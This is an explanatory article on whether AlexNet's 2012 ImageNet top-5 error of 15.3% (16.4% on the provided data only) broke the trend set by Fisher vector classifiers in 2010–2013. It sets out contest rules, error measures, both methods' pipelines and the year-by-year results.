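# AlexNet's 2012 ImageNet result: was it a break in the trend of image classification error?

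## What was the ImageNet challenge, and how was error measured?

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly contest, running from 2010 to 2017, in which computer programs tried to name the objects in photographs. The best entry of 2011, from Xerox Research Centre Europe, had an error of 25.8%. In October 2012, AlexNet won with an error of 15.3%, while the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and entered it under the team name SuperVision. It was a convolutional network, meaning a neural network whose early layers apply the same small learned filters across the whole image.

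AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) argues that an advanced AI system would be more likely to surprise everyone and shift power abruptly if it arrived in a large leap, so whether AI progresses smoothly or in leaps matters to people who plan for it. ImageNet is an obvious place to look for a past leap because error fell by ten percentage points in one year, when several strong research groups were already working on the test.

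### The images and the contest

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that whippet sits under dog and dog under mammal. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the first five contests, gives its size as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The organisers found candidate pictures by querying search engines in several languages, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture matched its category. Harder categories required more votes, so five people might have to agree that a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it showed a cat of any kind. When the organisers later checked 1,500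 of the contest's test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

The contest used a small part of this collection. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, invited entries in April 2010. *Announcing the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC2010)* (Li, 2010) presented the contest as a complement to PASCAL VOC, an older image recognition competition. PASCAL VOC had 20 categories and 19,737 images that year, while ILSVRC had 1,000 categories and more than a million images. No category in the contest contains another, so a program never has to choose between "dog" and "whippet" when both would be true.

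Each contest divided its images into three sets. Teams trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled images. They used a further 50,000 labelled images, the validation set, to check how well a system did on pictures it had not learned from, and to adjust it. The score came from the test set, which the organisers released without labels. Teams sent in their guesses and the organisers marked them, so nobody could tune a system to the right answers. In the rules from ImageNet (2012), the organisers also promised to remove duplicates, so that no validation or test image would appear in the training data. That year, teams received the training images in June and the test images in July, and had until 30 September to submit.

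Russakovsky and colleagues give these sizes for the three contests that matter most here:

| Contest | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Categories changed since the year before | Teams in classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,261,406 | 50,000 | 150,000 | – | 11 |
| 2011 | 1,229,413 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 321 | 4 |
| 2012 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 90 | 6 |

### Five guesses per image

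All the percentages above are top-5 errors. For each test image, a program lists five categories in order of confidence, and the image counts as correct if any of the five matches its label. The challenge allowed five guesses because each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. Labelling every object in every image would have cost too much.

In symbols, let $C_i$ be the label of image $i$ and $c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{i5}$ the program's five guesses. Let $d(c_{ij}, C_i)$ be 0 if guess $j$ matches the label and 1 if it does not. Over $N$ test images,

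$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j}\, d(c_{ij}, C_i).$$

Because the error is the minimum of the five values of $d$, one match among the five guesses makes an image's error 0. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph that shows both a strawberry and an apple but has the single label "strawberry". If a program answers apple, strawberry, fig, orange and pomegranate, the values of $d$ are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the minimum is 0 and the image counts as correct. If the program leaves out strawberry, the image counts as a full error, even if apple is among the guesses. On a test set of 100,000 images, an error of 26.2% means that the assigned label was missing from the five guesses for about 26,200 images.

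Top-1 error counts only the first guess. The program in the example guessed apple first, so by this measure it got the image wrong, even though the picture contains an apple. Top-1 error can never be lower than top-5 error, and in practice it is much higher. *ImageNet classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2010), by the winners of the first contest, reported a top-5 accuracy of 71.8% and a top-1 accuracy of 52.9%. The same system on the same images therefore had a top-5 error of 28.2% and a top-1 error of 47.1%. Comparing one year's top-1 error with a later year's top-5 error could show a large fall even if the systems had not improved.

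In 2010 and 2011 the organisers also used a third measure, hierarchical error, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. The entries ranked in the same order on all three measures, and from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error. ImageNet (2010) and ImageNet (2011) define top-5 error in the same terms as the 2012 rules.

A program that picked five categories at random would have an error of 99.5%. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people on images from the 2012 test set. One, after practising on 500 images, had an error of 5.1% on 1,500. The other practised on only 100 and had an error of 12.0% on 258, often failing to consider the right category. The 2011 and 2012 scores were much better than random guessing and well short of the better human result. About 0.3% of images had wrong labels, too few to affect the scores much.

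Chance in the choice of test images also matters little. Russakovsky and colleagues redrew the test set at random many times, allowing repeats, and scored each entry on every draw. In 99.9% of the draws, the error rate fell between 25.7% and 26.7% for the Tokyo entry of 2012, and between 14.9% and 15.7% for AlexNet's best entry. The gap of more than ten points is far too large to be explained by a lucky sample of photographs.

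### What teams could enter

AlexNet's headline error of 15.3% came from an outside-data entry, which trained on extra images from the wider ImageNet collection as well as those the contest supplied. The same team's provided-data entry, which used only the contest's images, had an error of 16.4%. The 2011 figure of 25.8% and the 2012 runner-up's 26.2% both come from provided-data entries, so 16.4% is the fairer figure to compare with them.

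The status of outside data was somewhat unclear at the time. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the rules from 2010 to 2013 limited teams to the supplied images, and the organisers didn't open a separate track for entries using outside data until 2014. Yet the official results from ImageNet (2012) listed the outside-data entry first, with a note about its extra training data, which is how 15.3% became the number people remember. When the organisers plotted progress from year to year, they used only entries trained on the supplied images.

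Most of the leading entries were also ensembles, meaning the team averaged or added up the predictions of several trained models. Different models tend to make different mistakes, and combining them cancels some of these out. The Tokyo team trained four classifiers, each using a different description of the image. Simply adding their scores gave an error of 27.0%, and adding them with learned weights reduced it to 26.2%. Oxford's best entry also had an error of 27.0%, so the weighting increased Tokyo's lead from about 0.03 percentage points to 0.8. Teams could submit several versions, and people quote each team's best result. Contest scores therefore show the best a team could achieve by the deadline, which may be much better than any of its single models achieved.

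### Can the years be compared?

The organisers changed some of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and 2012, then kept the list fixed. In 2011 they added a trial task in which programs also had to mark where the object was, so they removed categories without clear edges, such as "New Zealand beach". They changed 321 categories that year. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120.

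Russakovsky and colleagues still treat the years as comparable because the task kept about the same scale, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. This is good evidence that the tests were similar in size, but weaker evidence that they were equally difficult, since some categories are harder to classify than others. If the 2012 images were easier, part of the drop in error would be due to the change in images.

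The results of returning teams suggest otherwise. A group from Xerox and the French institute INRIA told the organisers in 2012 that better training had improved its results on the validation set by about 2% over the previous year's method. But its contest error was 27.1%, worse than the 25.8% with which Xerox won in 2011. The University of Amsterdam reported an error about 8% lower than that of its 2011 system, also on the validation set, but its contest error fell only from 31.0% to 29.6%, a proportional drop of less than 5%. Neither team entered the same system twice, so these cases prove little by themselves, but both suggest that the 2012 test was, if anything, slightly harder than the 2011 test.

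The comparison with the 2012 runner-up, from Tokyo, avoids this difficulty because both systems were tested on the same photographs. The dog categories also don't explain AlexNet's lead. In a follow-up analysis of the 2012 results, the ImageNet team found that AlexNet beat the runner-up in nearly all categories.

### What would count as a break in the trend

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses "discontinuity" for an advance that pushes some measure of progress well beyond where the earlier trend would have put it. A large fall in error may not qualify. If error had been dropping by ten points every year, another ten-point drop would have continued the trend. The group measures the size of a discontinuity in years of earlier progress, so the result depends on a judgment about what the earlier trend was.

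There is little data for judging whether AlexNet broke a trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier points to make that judgement. The 2012 contest had exactly two, and only four teams took part in the second. Two points determine a line, but they don't show how far results usually scatter around it. AI Impacts reserves the word "robust" for cases where the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result plainly departed from it, which is hard to establish from two points.

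A jump in level is also different from a change in rate. The steamship *Great Eastern* was a jump in level. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes it as about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but shipbuilders then took about forty years to make anything larger, so it did not start a new trend. Land speed records changed in rate. The first record by a jet-propelled vehicle was not far above the earlier trend, but AI Impacts found that the record, which had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year, soon began to rise by 164. Someone looking only for sudden jumps could have missed this change.

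A sudden jump and a faster rate of progress can also occur together. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the highest temperature at which any known substance conducts electricity without resistance, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The yearly rate of improvement also rose, from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees. Grace sees this mainly as a new technology bringing a new rate of progress.

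AI Impacts recognizes a new, faster trend only after two fast steps in a row. The 2012 score alone could therefore show at most a one-time jump in performance. Whether image classification had also begun to improve faster depended on other teams' results from 2013 onwards.

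## How did classifiers work before AlexNet, and how fast were they improving?

Before AlexNet, the best image classifiers worked in two stages. A procedure designed largely by hand turned each photograph into a long list of numbers, and a simple classifier then learned which lists belonged to which category. By 2012 the leading version was the Fisher vector method. The four teams that finished closest behind AlexNet all used it.

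### From photograph to five guesses

Oxford's 2012 entry used the Fisher vector method in nearly its standard form, according to the team's summary on ImageNet's results page. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) explains the steps in detail.

The program first cuts the picture into small overlapping squares, or patches. Sánchez and colleagues' version shrinks the picture to about 100,000 pixels, then takes a 24-pixel-wide patch every four pixels and repeats this at five scales. One picture yields about 10,000 patches.

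The program then describes each patch in two ways. A SIFT descriptor (short for scale-invariant feature transform) uses 128 numbers to record how strongly brightness changes in different directions across the patch. A colour descriptor uses 96 numbers to summarise the patch's colours. Researchers designed both by hand, and both are the same for every category. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then reduces each descriptor to 64 numbers by keeping the combinations that vary most. This step raised average precision, where higher is better, from 54.5% to more than 60% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 images.

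The next step compares the goldfish's patches with patches in general. Beforehand, the researchers fit a Gaussian mixture model to about a million descriptors from many photographs. This model treats all patches as coming from a fixed number of overlapping clusters (Oxford used 1,024), each with its own average and spread. One cluster might correspond roughly to horizontal edges and another to smooth blue areas.

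The Fisher vector records how the patches in one photograph differ from these clusters. Let $T$ be the number of patches and $x_t$ the descriptor of patch $t$. Cluster $k$ has average $\mu_k$, standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and weight $w_k$, its share of all patches. Let $\gamma_t(k)$ be the probability that patch $t$ belongs to cluster $k$. For each cluster, and for each number in the descriptor, the program computes two values:

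$$G_{\mu,k} = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_k}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma_t(k)\,\frac{x_t - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

$$G_{\sigma,k} = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{2w_k}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma_t(k)\left[\frac{(x_t-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2} - 1\right]$$

These gradients show how the cluster's average and spread would have to change to fit this photograph better. For example, suppose a cluster has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If a photograph has three patches with values 12, 12 and 14, then $G_\mu$ is the average of 1, 1 and 2, or about 1.33, so the patches lie above the cluster's average. If the patches have values 8, 10 and 12, $G_\mu$ is 0. An older method, the bag of visual words, only counted the patches in each cluster, so it would have recorded 3 for both photographs. On PASCAL VOC 2007, Sánchez and colleagues found an average precision of 46.9% using such counts alone and 61.8% using the two gradients.

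With $D$ numbers per descriptor and $K$ clusters, the vector has $2DK$ numbers. Oxford added each patch's horizontal and vertical position to its descriptor. If it had first reduced the descriptor to the usual 64 numbers, adding the position would make 66. With 1,024 clusters, the vector would then have 2 × 66 × 1,024 = 135,168 numbers, which matches the figure of about 135,000 that the team reported. Oxford computed one such vector for SIFT and one for colour and joined them, giving about 270,000 numbers per photograph.

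Next, the program replaces each number with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the sign, so that a pattern repeated across the picture, such as rippling water, counts for less. It then scales the vector to length 1.

Vectors this long were hard to store. *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification*, Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink's slides on Xerox's 2010 entry, puts the total for the contest's images at 1.4 terabytes for each type of descriptor. Xerox and Oxford both compressed the vectors with product quantisation, which typically cuts a vector into groups of eight numbers and replaces each group with the closest of 256 patterns learned beforehand. Eight numbers normally take 32 bytes, while a choice among 256 patterns takes one, so the vector shrinks 32-fold. Xerox also saved space by skipping clusters to which no patch belonged. Together, these two methods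 reduced its 1.4 terabytes to 20 gigabytes, which fits in a computer's working memory.

Finally, the program scores the photograph for each of the 1,000 categories, using a separate linear support vector machine for each one. This classifier multiplies every number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers train the goldfish classifier, for example, to give high scores to goldfish and low scores to everything else. The program guesses the five categories with the highest scores.

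| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| SIFT and colour descriptors | Designed by hand |
| Reduction to 64 numbers | Learned from patches, without labels |
| Gaussian mixture model | Learned from patches, without labels |
| Fisher vector, square root and scaling | Fixed formulas |
| Product quantisation | Learned from Fisher vectors, without labels |
| 1,000 linear classifiers | Learned from labelled photographs |

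The labels affected only the last step, which consisted of 1,000 classifiers with 270,000 weights each, or 270 million weights in total. If the descriptors left out a detail that separates two breeds of dog, the classifiers could not recover it, however many labelled photographs they were trained on.

### What the winners changed in 2010 and 2011

Most of the eleven teams in the first contest were far behind the leaders. In ImageNet's 2010 results, NEC-UIUC, a group from NEC Labs America, the University of Illinois and Rutgers, came first with a top-5 error of 28.2%. Xerox came second with 33.6%, the University of Tokyo third with 44.6%, and the University of California, Irvine, fourth with 46.6%. The median team's error was 58.3%.

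NEC-UIUC's system had the same general design as Xerox's. It described patches with SIFT and local binary patterns, a measure of texture, then encoded them in long vectors and trained linear classifiers. Much of its lead came from combining systems. With only one way of encoding the patches, its error was 34.6%, slightly worse than Xerox's. Sánchez and colleagues count six sub-systems in the winning entry. The 2010 figure, the starting point for any trend, therefore already reflects a good deal of combining systems.

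Xerox's entry used a recently improved version of its own method, the Fisher vector, which had been around for several years without clearly outperforming the bag of visual words. Perronnin, Sánchez and Mensink (2010), in *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large-Scale Image Classification*, raised its average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 47.9% to 58.3% with a few changes, including the square root and the scaling described above.

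NEC-UIUC did not return in 2011. Xerox won with 25.8%, ahead of Amsterdam with 31.0%, Tokyo with 36.0% and Japan's National Institute of Informatics with 50.5%. Xerox had kept its method and made it bigger. Sánchez and Perronnin (2011), in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, tested versions of different sizes on the 2010 images:

| Version | Numbers per image | Top-5 error |
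|---|---|---|
| SIFT, whole image only | 32,768 | 53.8% |
| SIFT, with separate vectors for eight parts of the image | 262,144 | 43.9% |
| SIFT, with four parts, four times as many clusters, ten times as many patches and longer training | about 524,000 | 32.1% |
| The same, plus colour | two vectors of about 524,000 | 25.7% |

Longer vectors helped mainly because the contest had so many categories. When Sánchez and Perronnin used only 10 categories, using 256 clusters instead of 16 to make the vectors longer raised accuracy from 97.5% to 98.2%. With all 1,000 categories, the same change raised it from 32.7% to 46.2%. Compression made the longer vectors practical by cutting the time their computer spent reading data, which had left only one of its 16 processing units busy. With all 16 working at once, training the full system took about three and a half days per type of descriptor.

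These experiments also measure progress more cleanly than the contest scores, because they use the same photographs as the 2010 contest. On those photographs, Xerox's error fell from 33.6% to 25.7% in about a year. The best error by any team fell much less, from 28.2% to 25.7%, because Xerox had started behind NEC-UIUC. The winning contest error fell by almost the same amount, from 28.2% to 25.8%, a relative drop of 8.5%.

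Xerox's error was 25.7% on the 2010 images and 25.8% in the 2011 contest. The contest entry may have differed in some details from the published system, but the similar results suggest that replacing 321 categories in 2011 made the test little harder or easier.

### Did progress stall in 2012?

In 2012, the best entry other than AlexNet had a slightly higher error than the previous year's winner. The table gives each team's best result with this older approach, using figures from Russakovsky and colleagues and from ImageNet's results pages.

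| Team | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-UIUC | 28.2% | – | – | – |
| Xerox (with INRIA in 2012) | 33.6% | 25.8% | 27.1% | – |
| Tokyo | 44.6% | 36.0% | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| Amsterdam | – | 31.0% | 29.6% | – |
| Oxford | – | – | 27.0% | 23.1% |
| National University of Singapore | – | – | – | 22.4% |

The four main entries of 2012 had similar error rates partly because the teams had come to use the same method. Amsterdam wrote that it had extended the approach of the previous year's winners by adding more detailed colour descriptors. In 2010, Tokyo had relied on visual-word counts and several simpler descriptions of shape and colour. By 2012 it was computing Fisher vectors from four kinds of descriptor, and its error had fallen by more than 18 points. A fifth team, from INRIA and Xerox, had an error of 34.5%, but it was testing a simpler classifier that assigned each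 image to the category with the nearest average vector. Even when the team tuned this classifier on the 2010 images and used the 2012 images only to compute the category averages, the error rose only to 38.0%.

The method seemed to be running out of easy gains. Oxford's basic Fisher vector system had an error of 27.3%. The team then trained an object detector for every category and further classifiers on the regions the detectors found. Combining all the scores gave its best entry, with an error of 27.0%. Longer vectors still helped, but they required far more computing resources. Xerox and INRIA entered one system with about 64,000 numbers per image, which had an error of 33.4%, and another with about a million, which had an error of 27.1%.

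But the returning teams' results suggested that the test had also become harder. The 2% that Xerox and INRIA gained on the validation images helps to show by how much. *Towards Good Practice in Large-Scale Learning for Image Classification* (Perronnin, Akata and colleagues, 2012) describes the changes in training behind that gain. For each category, almost all the training images are negatives, pictures of something else. In 2011, Sánchez and Perronnin had trained each classifier on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The 2012 paper found that choosing the ratio by experiment could make a significant difference, while more elaborate training methods did no better than the simple one.

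The team's summary does not specify whether "2%" means two percentage points or 2% of the error. If it means two points, the old training method would have had an error of about 29% on the 2012 images, compared with 25.8% the year before, so the test had become about 3.3 points harder. If it means 2% of the error, the old method would have had an error of about 27.6%, and the test had become about 1.8 points harder. Both estimates assume that the gain carried over to the test images and that the two years' systems were otherwise equally good.

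Results on the 2010 and 2012 images support the same conclusion. Sánchez and colleagues built a system with about 64,000 numbers per image, half from SIFT and half from colour, that had an error of 28.0% on the 2010 images. The Xerox and INRIA entry, which had the same design and size, had an error of 33.4% on the 2012 images. The systems may have differed in other ways, such as the number of patches, so the 5.4-point gap is only a rough guide.

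The new dog breeds are the most likely cause. ImageNet's slides on the 2010 contest list dogs among the hardest groups of categories. The average error across all entries was 62% for dogs, 46% for vehicles and 35% for geological formations. If each of the 90 breeds added in 2012 was 16 points harder than the category it replaced, the gap between dogs and vehicles, the overall error would rise by about 1.4 points. The real effect was probably larger. The number of dog categories rose from 31 in 2010 to 120 in 2012, so a program had many more similar breeds to confuse and still only five guesses per image.

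The older approach therefore probably improved by a few points in 2012, but the harder categories hid the improvement. Xerox's progress did slow, from 7.9 points in the year it scaled up its system to at most about two points from better training. Its scores are consistent with a method that had already made its largest gains but was still improving.

### The older approach in 2013

The 2013 results are easier to interpret because the categories and test images stayed the same. Most teams had switched to convolutional networks by then, but ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists three strong entries that used the older approach. All three beat that approach's best 2012 result, an error rate of 26.2%.

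The National University of Singapore (NUS) had the lowest error of the three, at 22.4%. NUS took the system with which it had won a PASCAL VOC competition in 2012 and changed how that system encoded patches. The new version adjusted the Gaussian mixture model to fit each photograph's patches, then used the adjusted averages and spreads to describe the photograph. Sánchez and colleagues point out that a mixture adjusted this way holds essentially the same information as a Fisher vector, so the NUS method was closely related to the one that Xerox, Oxford and Tokyo had used.

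Oxford made a larger change with its Deep Fisher Network, which had an error of 23.1%, down from 27.0% the year before. The ordinary method computes one Fisher vector for the whole photograph. Oxford stacked two layers of Fisher vector encoding, with the second applied to the output of the first, and added a step between them that shortened the vectors. It now used the image labels to train this step as well as the final classifiers. The descriptors were still standard SIFT and colour.

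The Tokyo team changed its method the least. It again turned hand-designed descriptors into Fisher-based vectors, trained linear classifiers on them and took a weighted sum of the classifiers' scores. It used a version of its earlier training algorithm that averages the classifier's weights during training. Its error fell from 26.2% to 24.4%.

Some systems built on hand-designed features did poorly. IBM's baseline entry had an error of 66.3%. A two-person team that included a high school student combined 15 kinds of feature and had an error of 82.0%. The leading groups' low error rates depended on years of refinement as well as on the general approach.

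From 2012 to 2013, the best error with the older approach fell by 3.8 points, or 14% of the earlier error, which was faster than the fall between the winning entries of 2010 and 2011. This may overstate the pace of improvement. NUS was new to the contest and brought a system it had developed elsewhere, so some of its advantage may have existed in 2012. Oxford's team had seen AlexNet win, and its design borrowed the idea of stacked layers from neural networks. Tokyo's improvement of 1.7 points, before rounding, is a better guide to what a returning team could gain from ordinary refinements in a year.

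The older features also remained useful in combination with the new ones. Oxford's convolutional network had an error of 17.7% by itself, and 15.2% when the team combined its predictions with those of the Deep Fisher Network. But the error of the best older system in 2013, used alone, was still six points higher than AlexNet's 16.4% on the same photographs a year earlier.

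## What was AlexNet, and what exactly did it score?

AlexNet took the colour values of a photograph's pixels as input and produced a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. It used no hand-designed descriptors and learned all its filters from labelled photographs, whereas in the Fisher vector method the labels affected only the final classifiers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the design and reports several error rates, which people often confuse.

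### From pixels to probabilities

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and a learned constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The output becomes an input to neurons in the next layer.

In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small area, and neurons at different places use the same weights. A set of shared weights is called a filter. Suppose a filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 slides along a row of pixels with brightness values 10, 10, 10, 50 and 50. The results are 0, 40 and 40, so this filter picks out places where the picture changes from dark to light. Sharing weights makes sense for photographs because the same kinds of structure can appear anywhere in a picture, as *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava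 and colleagues, 2012) explains.

It also greatly reduces the number of weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, with one weight per pixel for each of three colours. That is 363 weights per filter and 34,848 in the layer. If each of the layer's 290,400 neurons had its own weights, the layer would need about 105 million.

The fixed function in AlexNet is the rectified linear unit, $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If the row of pixels went from light to dark, the filter above would give −40, and the neuron's output would be 0. Most earlier networks used functions such as tanh, which level off for large totals. Where such a function is nearly flat, changing a weight hardly changes the output, so training is slow.

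Pooling then shrinks the grid of outputs. AlexNet's pooling layers take the largest value in each three-by-three block of a filter's outputs, with the blocks two steps apart so that they overlap. If an edge moves by a pixel, the largest value often stays the same.

The last layer produces one score, $z_k$, for each category $k$. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

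$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

If there were only three categories, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The five most probable categories are the program's five guesses.

### The eight layers

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The weight counts below follow from the layer sizes given in the paper.

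| Layer | Filters or neurons | Outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 290,400 | 34,848 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 186,624 | 307,200 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 64,896 | 884,736 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 64,896 | 663,552 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 43,264 | 442,368 |
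| 6, fully connected | 4,096 neurons | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 neurons | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 neurons | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

AlexNet has about 61 million weights and 659,000 neurons, which the paper rounds to 60 million and 650,000. The original paper gave 253,440 outputs for the first layer, which Krizhevsky and colleagues corrected to 290,400 when a magazine reprinted the paper in 2017. The three fully connected layers hold 96% of the weights, although the convolutional layers do most of the arithmetic because they apply each filter at many positions. In slides for the contest's workshop in October 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues counted 630 million connections between neurons.

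AlexNet did not have an unusually large number of weights. Oxford's Fisher vector entry of the same year had about 270 million, all in its final classifiers. AlexNet had fewer than a quarter as many, but they were spread over eight layers, so filters in later layers could respond to combinations of features that earlier layers had detected.

Pooling follows layers 1, 2 and 5. After layers 1 and 2 there is also a step called local response normalisation, which reduces a neuron's output when other filters respond strongly at the same position. If $a^i$ is the output of filter $i$ at some position, the new value is

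$$b^i = \frac{a^i}{\left(2 + 0.0001\sum_{j}(a^j)^2\right)^{0.75}}$$

where the sum covers filter $i$ and its four neighbours in an arbitrary, fixed order. An output of 100 becomes about 44 if the four neighbours are all at 0, and about 23 if they are all at 100 too.

### Training on two graphics cards

Training began with small random weights. For each training photograph, the program took the probability $p$ that the network gave to the correct category and computed a penalty of $-\log p$. The penalty is about 0.4 for a probability of 0.67 and about 2.4 for a probability of 0.09. Backpropagation, which works backwards from the last layer to the first, then calculated how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the penalty.

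The program averaged these slopes over a batch of 128 photographs before changing the weights. Let $w_i$ be a weight after $i$ updates, $g_i$ its average slope, $\epsilon$ the learning rate and $v_i$ the size of the last change. The rule was

$$v_{i+1} = 0.9\,v_i - 0.0005\,\epsilon\, w_i - \epsilon\, g_i, \qquad w_{i+1} = w_i + v_{i+1}$$

The last term of the first equation moves the weight in the direction that lowers the penalty. The first term, called momentum, carries over most of the previous change, so steps grow when they continue in the same direction. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a slope of 2 for two batches in a row, the weight falls by about 0.02 and then by about 0.038. The middle term pulls every weight slightly towards 0. The team started with a learning rate of 0.01 and divided it by ten, by hand, whenever the error on the validation images stopped improving, which happened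 three times.

Training went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, with roughly 900,000 updates, and took five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 graphics cards. Graphics cards, or GPUs, suit convolution well because they carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. These were consumer parts, and the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to the Computer History Museum article *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025).

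Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of the filters on each. To save time, the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. Filters in layer 3 take input from both cards, but those in layers 2, 4 and 5 take it only from their own card, so a filter in layer 2 is 48 deep even though layer 1 has 96 filters. In every run, the split also made the first-layer filters on one card mostly insensitive to colour and those on the other mostly specific to it.

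The system also needed little storage. Xerox's Fisher vectors for the 2010 contest took up 1.4 terabytes per type of descriptor before compression. The Toronto team stored only the photographs, which took up 27 gigabytes, and prepared each batch on the CPU while the GPUs processed an earlier one.

### How the team limited overfitting

A network with 60 million weights can fit 1.2 million training photographs closely and still do badly on new ones. The paper reports that this problem, called overfitting, was serious even with so much data. The team used two main remedies.

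The program increased the variety of the training pictures. It first shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side and kept the central square. During training it cut out a random 224-pixel square and flipped it left to right half the time. There are about 32 × 32 positions for the square and two orientations, which gives the paper's figure of 2,048 versions of each photograph, though these are very similar to one another. The program also shifted the colours, since a slight change in lighting doesn't change what object a photograph shows. It used principal component analysis to find the three main ways in which pixel colours vary across the training set, and added a small random amount of each to the whole picture.

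The other remedy was dropout, which Hinton and several colleagues had introduced that July. Each time a photograph went through the network in training, the program set the output of each neuron in layers 6 and 7 to 0 with a probability of one half. A neuron therefore could not depend on particular others being active. Hinton and colleagues also describe dropout as an efficient way of averaging a huge number of networks that share their weights. In testing, the program used all the neurons and halved their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of updates training needed.

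In testing, the program cut five squares from each photograph, one from each corner and one from the centre, added their mirror images, and averaged the ten sets of probabilities. Even the scores for a single network include this averaging.

### Four scores on the 2012 images

Krizhevsky and colleagues report these results for the 2012 contest:

| System | Training images | Top-1 error, validation | Top-5 error, validation | Top-5 error, test |
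|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Provided data | 40.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Five networks, averaged | Provided data | 38.1% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| One pretrained network | Outside data, then provided data | 39.0% | 16.6% | – |
| Seven networks, averaged | Five on provided data, two pretrained | 36.7% | 15.4% | 15.3% |

The team had test scores only for what it submitted, but found that validation and test errors differed by no more than 0.1 points.

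For the pretrained network, the team added a sixth convolutional layer and trained the network first on ImageNet's whole autumn 2011 release, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then on the contest's own images. The winning entry averaged the predictions of two networks pretrained on that release and the five ordinary ones. The 15.3% error is therefore the combined result of seven networks, two of which had trained on more than ten times as many photographs as any rival's system. The single network that the paper describes in detail had an error of 18.2%.

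16.4% is still the fair figure to compare with the earlier winners' results because, like theirs, it comes from an ensemble trained on the provided data. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), the organisers' overview for the October workshop, already used this figure, giving the year's best error as 0.16.

Averaging five networks accounts for only 1.8 points of the improvement. One network had an error of 18.2%, which was still eight points better than Tokyo's whole ensemble and about nine points better than Oxford's basic system, which used a single set of classifiers and had an error of 27.3%. Averaging large networks may have been more powerful than adding up a few linear classifiers. It was certainly convenient, because softmax outputs are already probabilities and the team could average them directly, while the scores of support vector machines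 first need adjusting to a common scale.

The organisers calculated 99.9% confidence intervals by resampling the test set. The intervals run from 16.04% to 16.80% for the five-network entry and from 25.71% to 26.65% for Tokyo's, a gap of almost nine points. They don't account for variation in training, since retraining the same design from different random weights would give a slightly different score, but that variation would have to be very large to matter here.

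### Where AlexNet won and where it lost

ImageNet's analysis of the 2012 results compares AlexNet with the Tokyo entry, listed as ISI, category by category. Each category has 100 test photographs, so a difference of 0.01 in accuracy is one photograph.

| Category | Better system | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weasel | AlexNet | 0.52 |
| Great Dane | AlexNet | 0.39 |
| Reel | AlexNet | 0.36 |
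| Spatula | AlexNet | 0.36 |
| Fountain | Tokyo | 0.06 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Tokyo | 0.06 |
| Chainlink fence | Tokyo | 0.06 |
| Sea slug | Tokyo | 0.05 |

These are among the largest differences in each direction, so the comparison is very lopsided. Tokyo's largest wins were by five or six photographs out of 100, and among 1,000 categories, a few differences of that size could easily arise by chance. Four small wins are also too few to show that Tokyo did better on fences and jigsaw puzzles because SIFT descriptors capture repeated patterns well.

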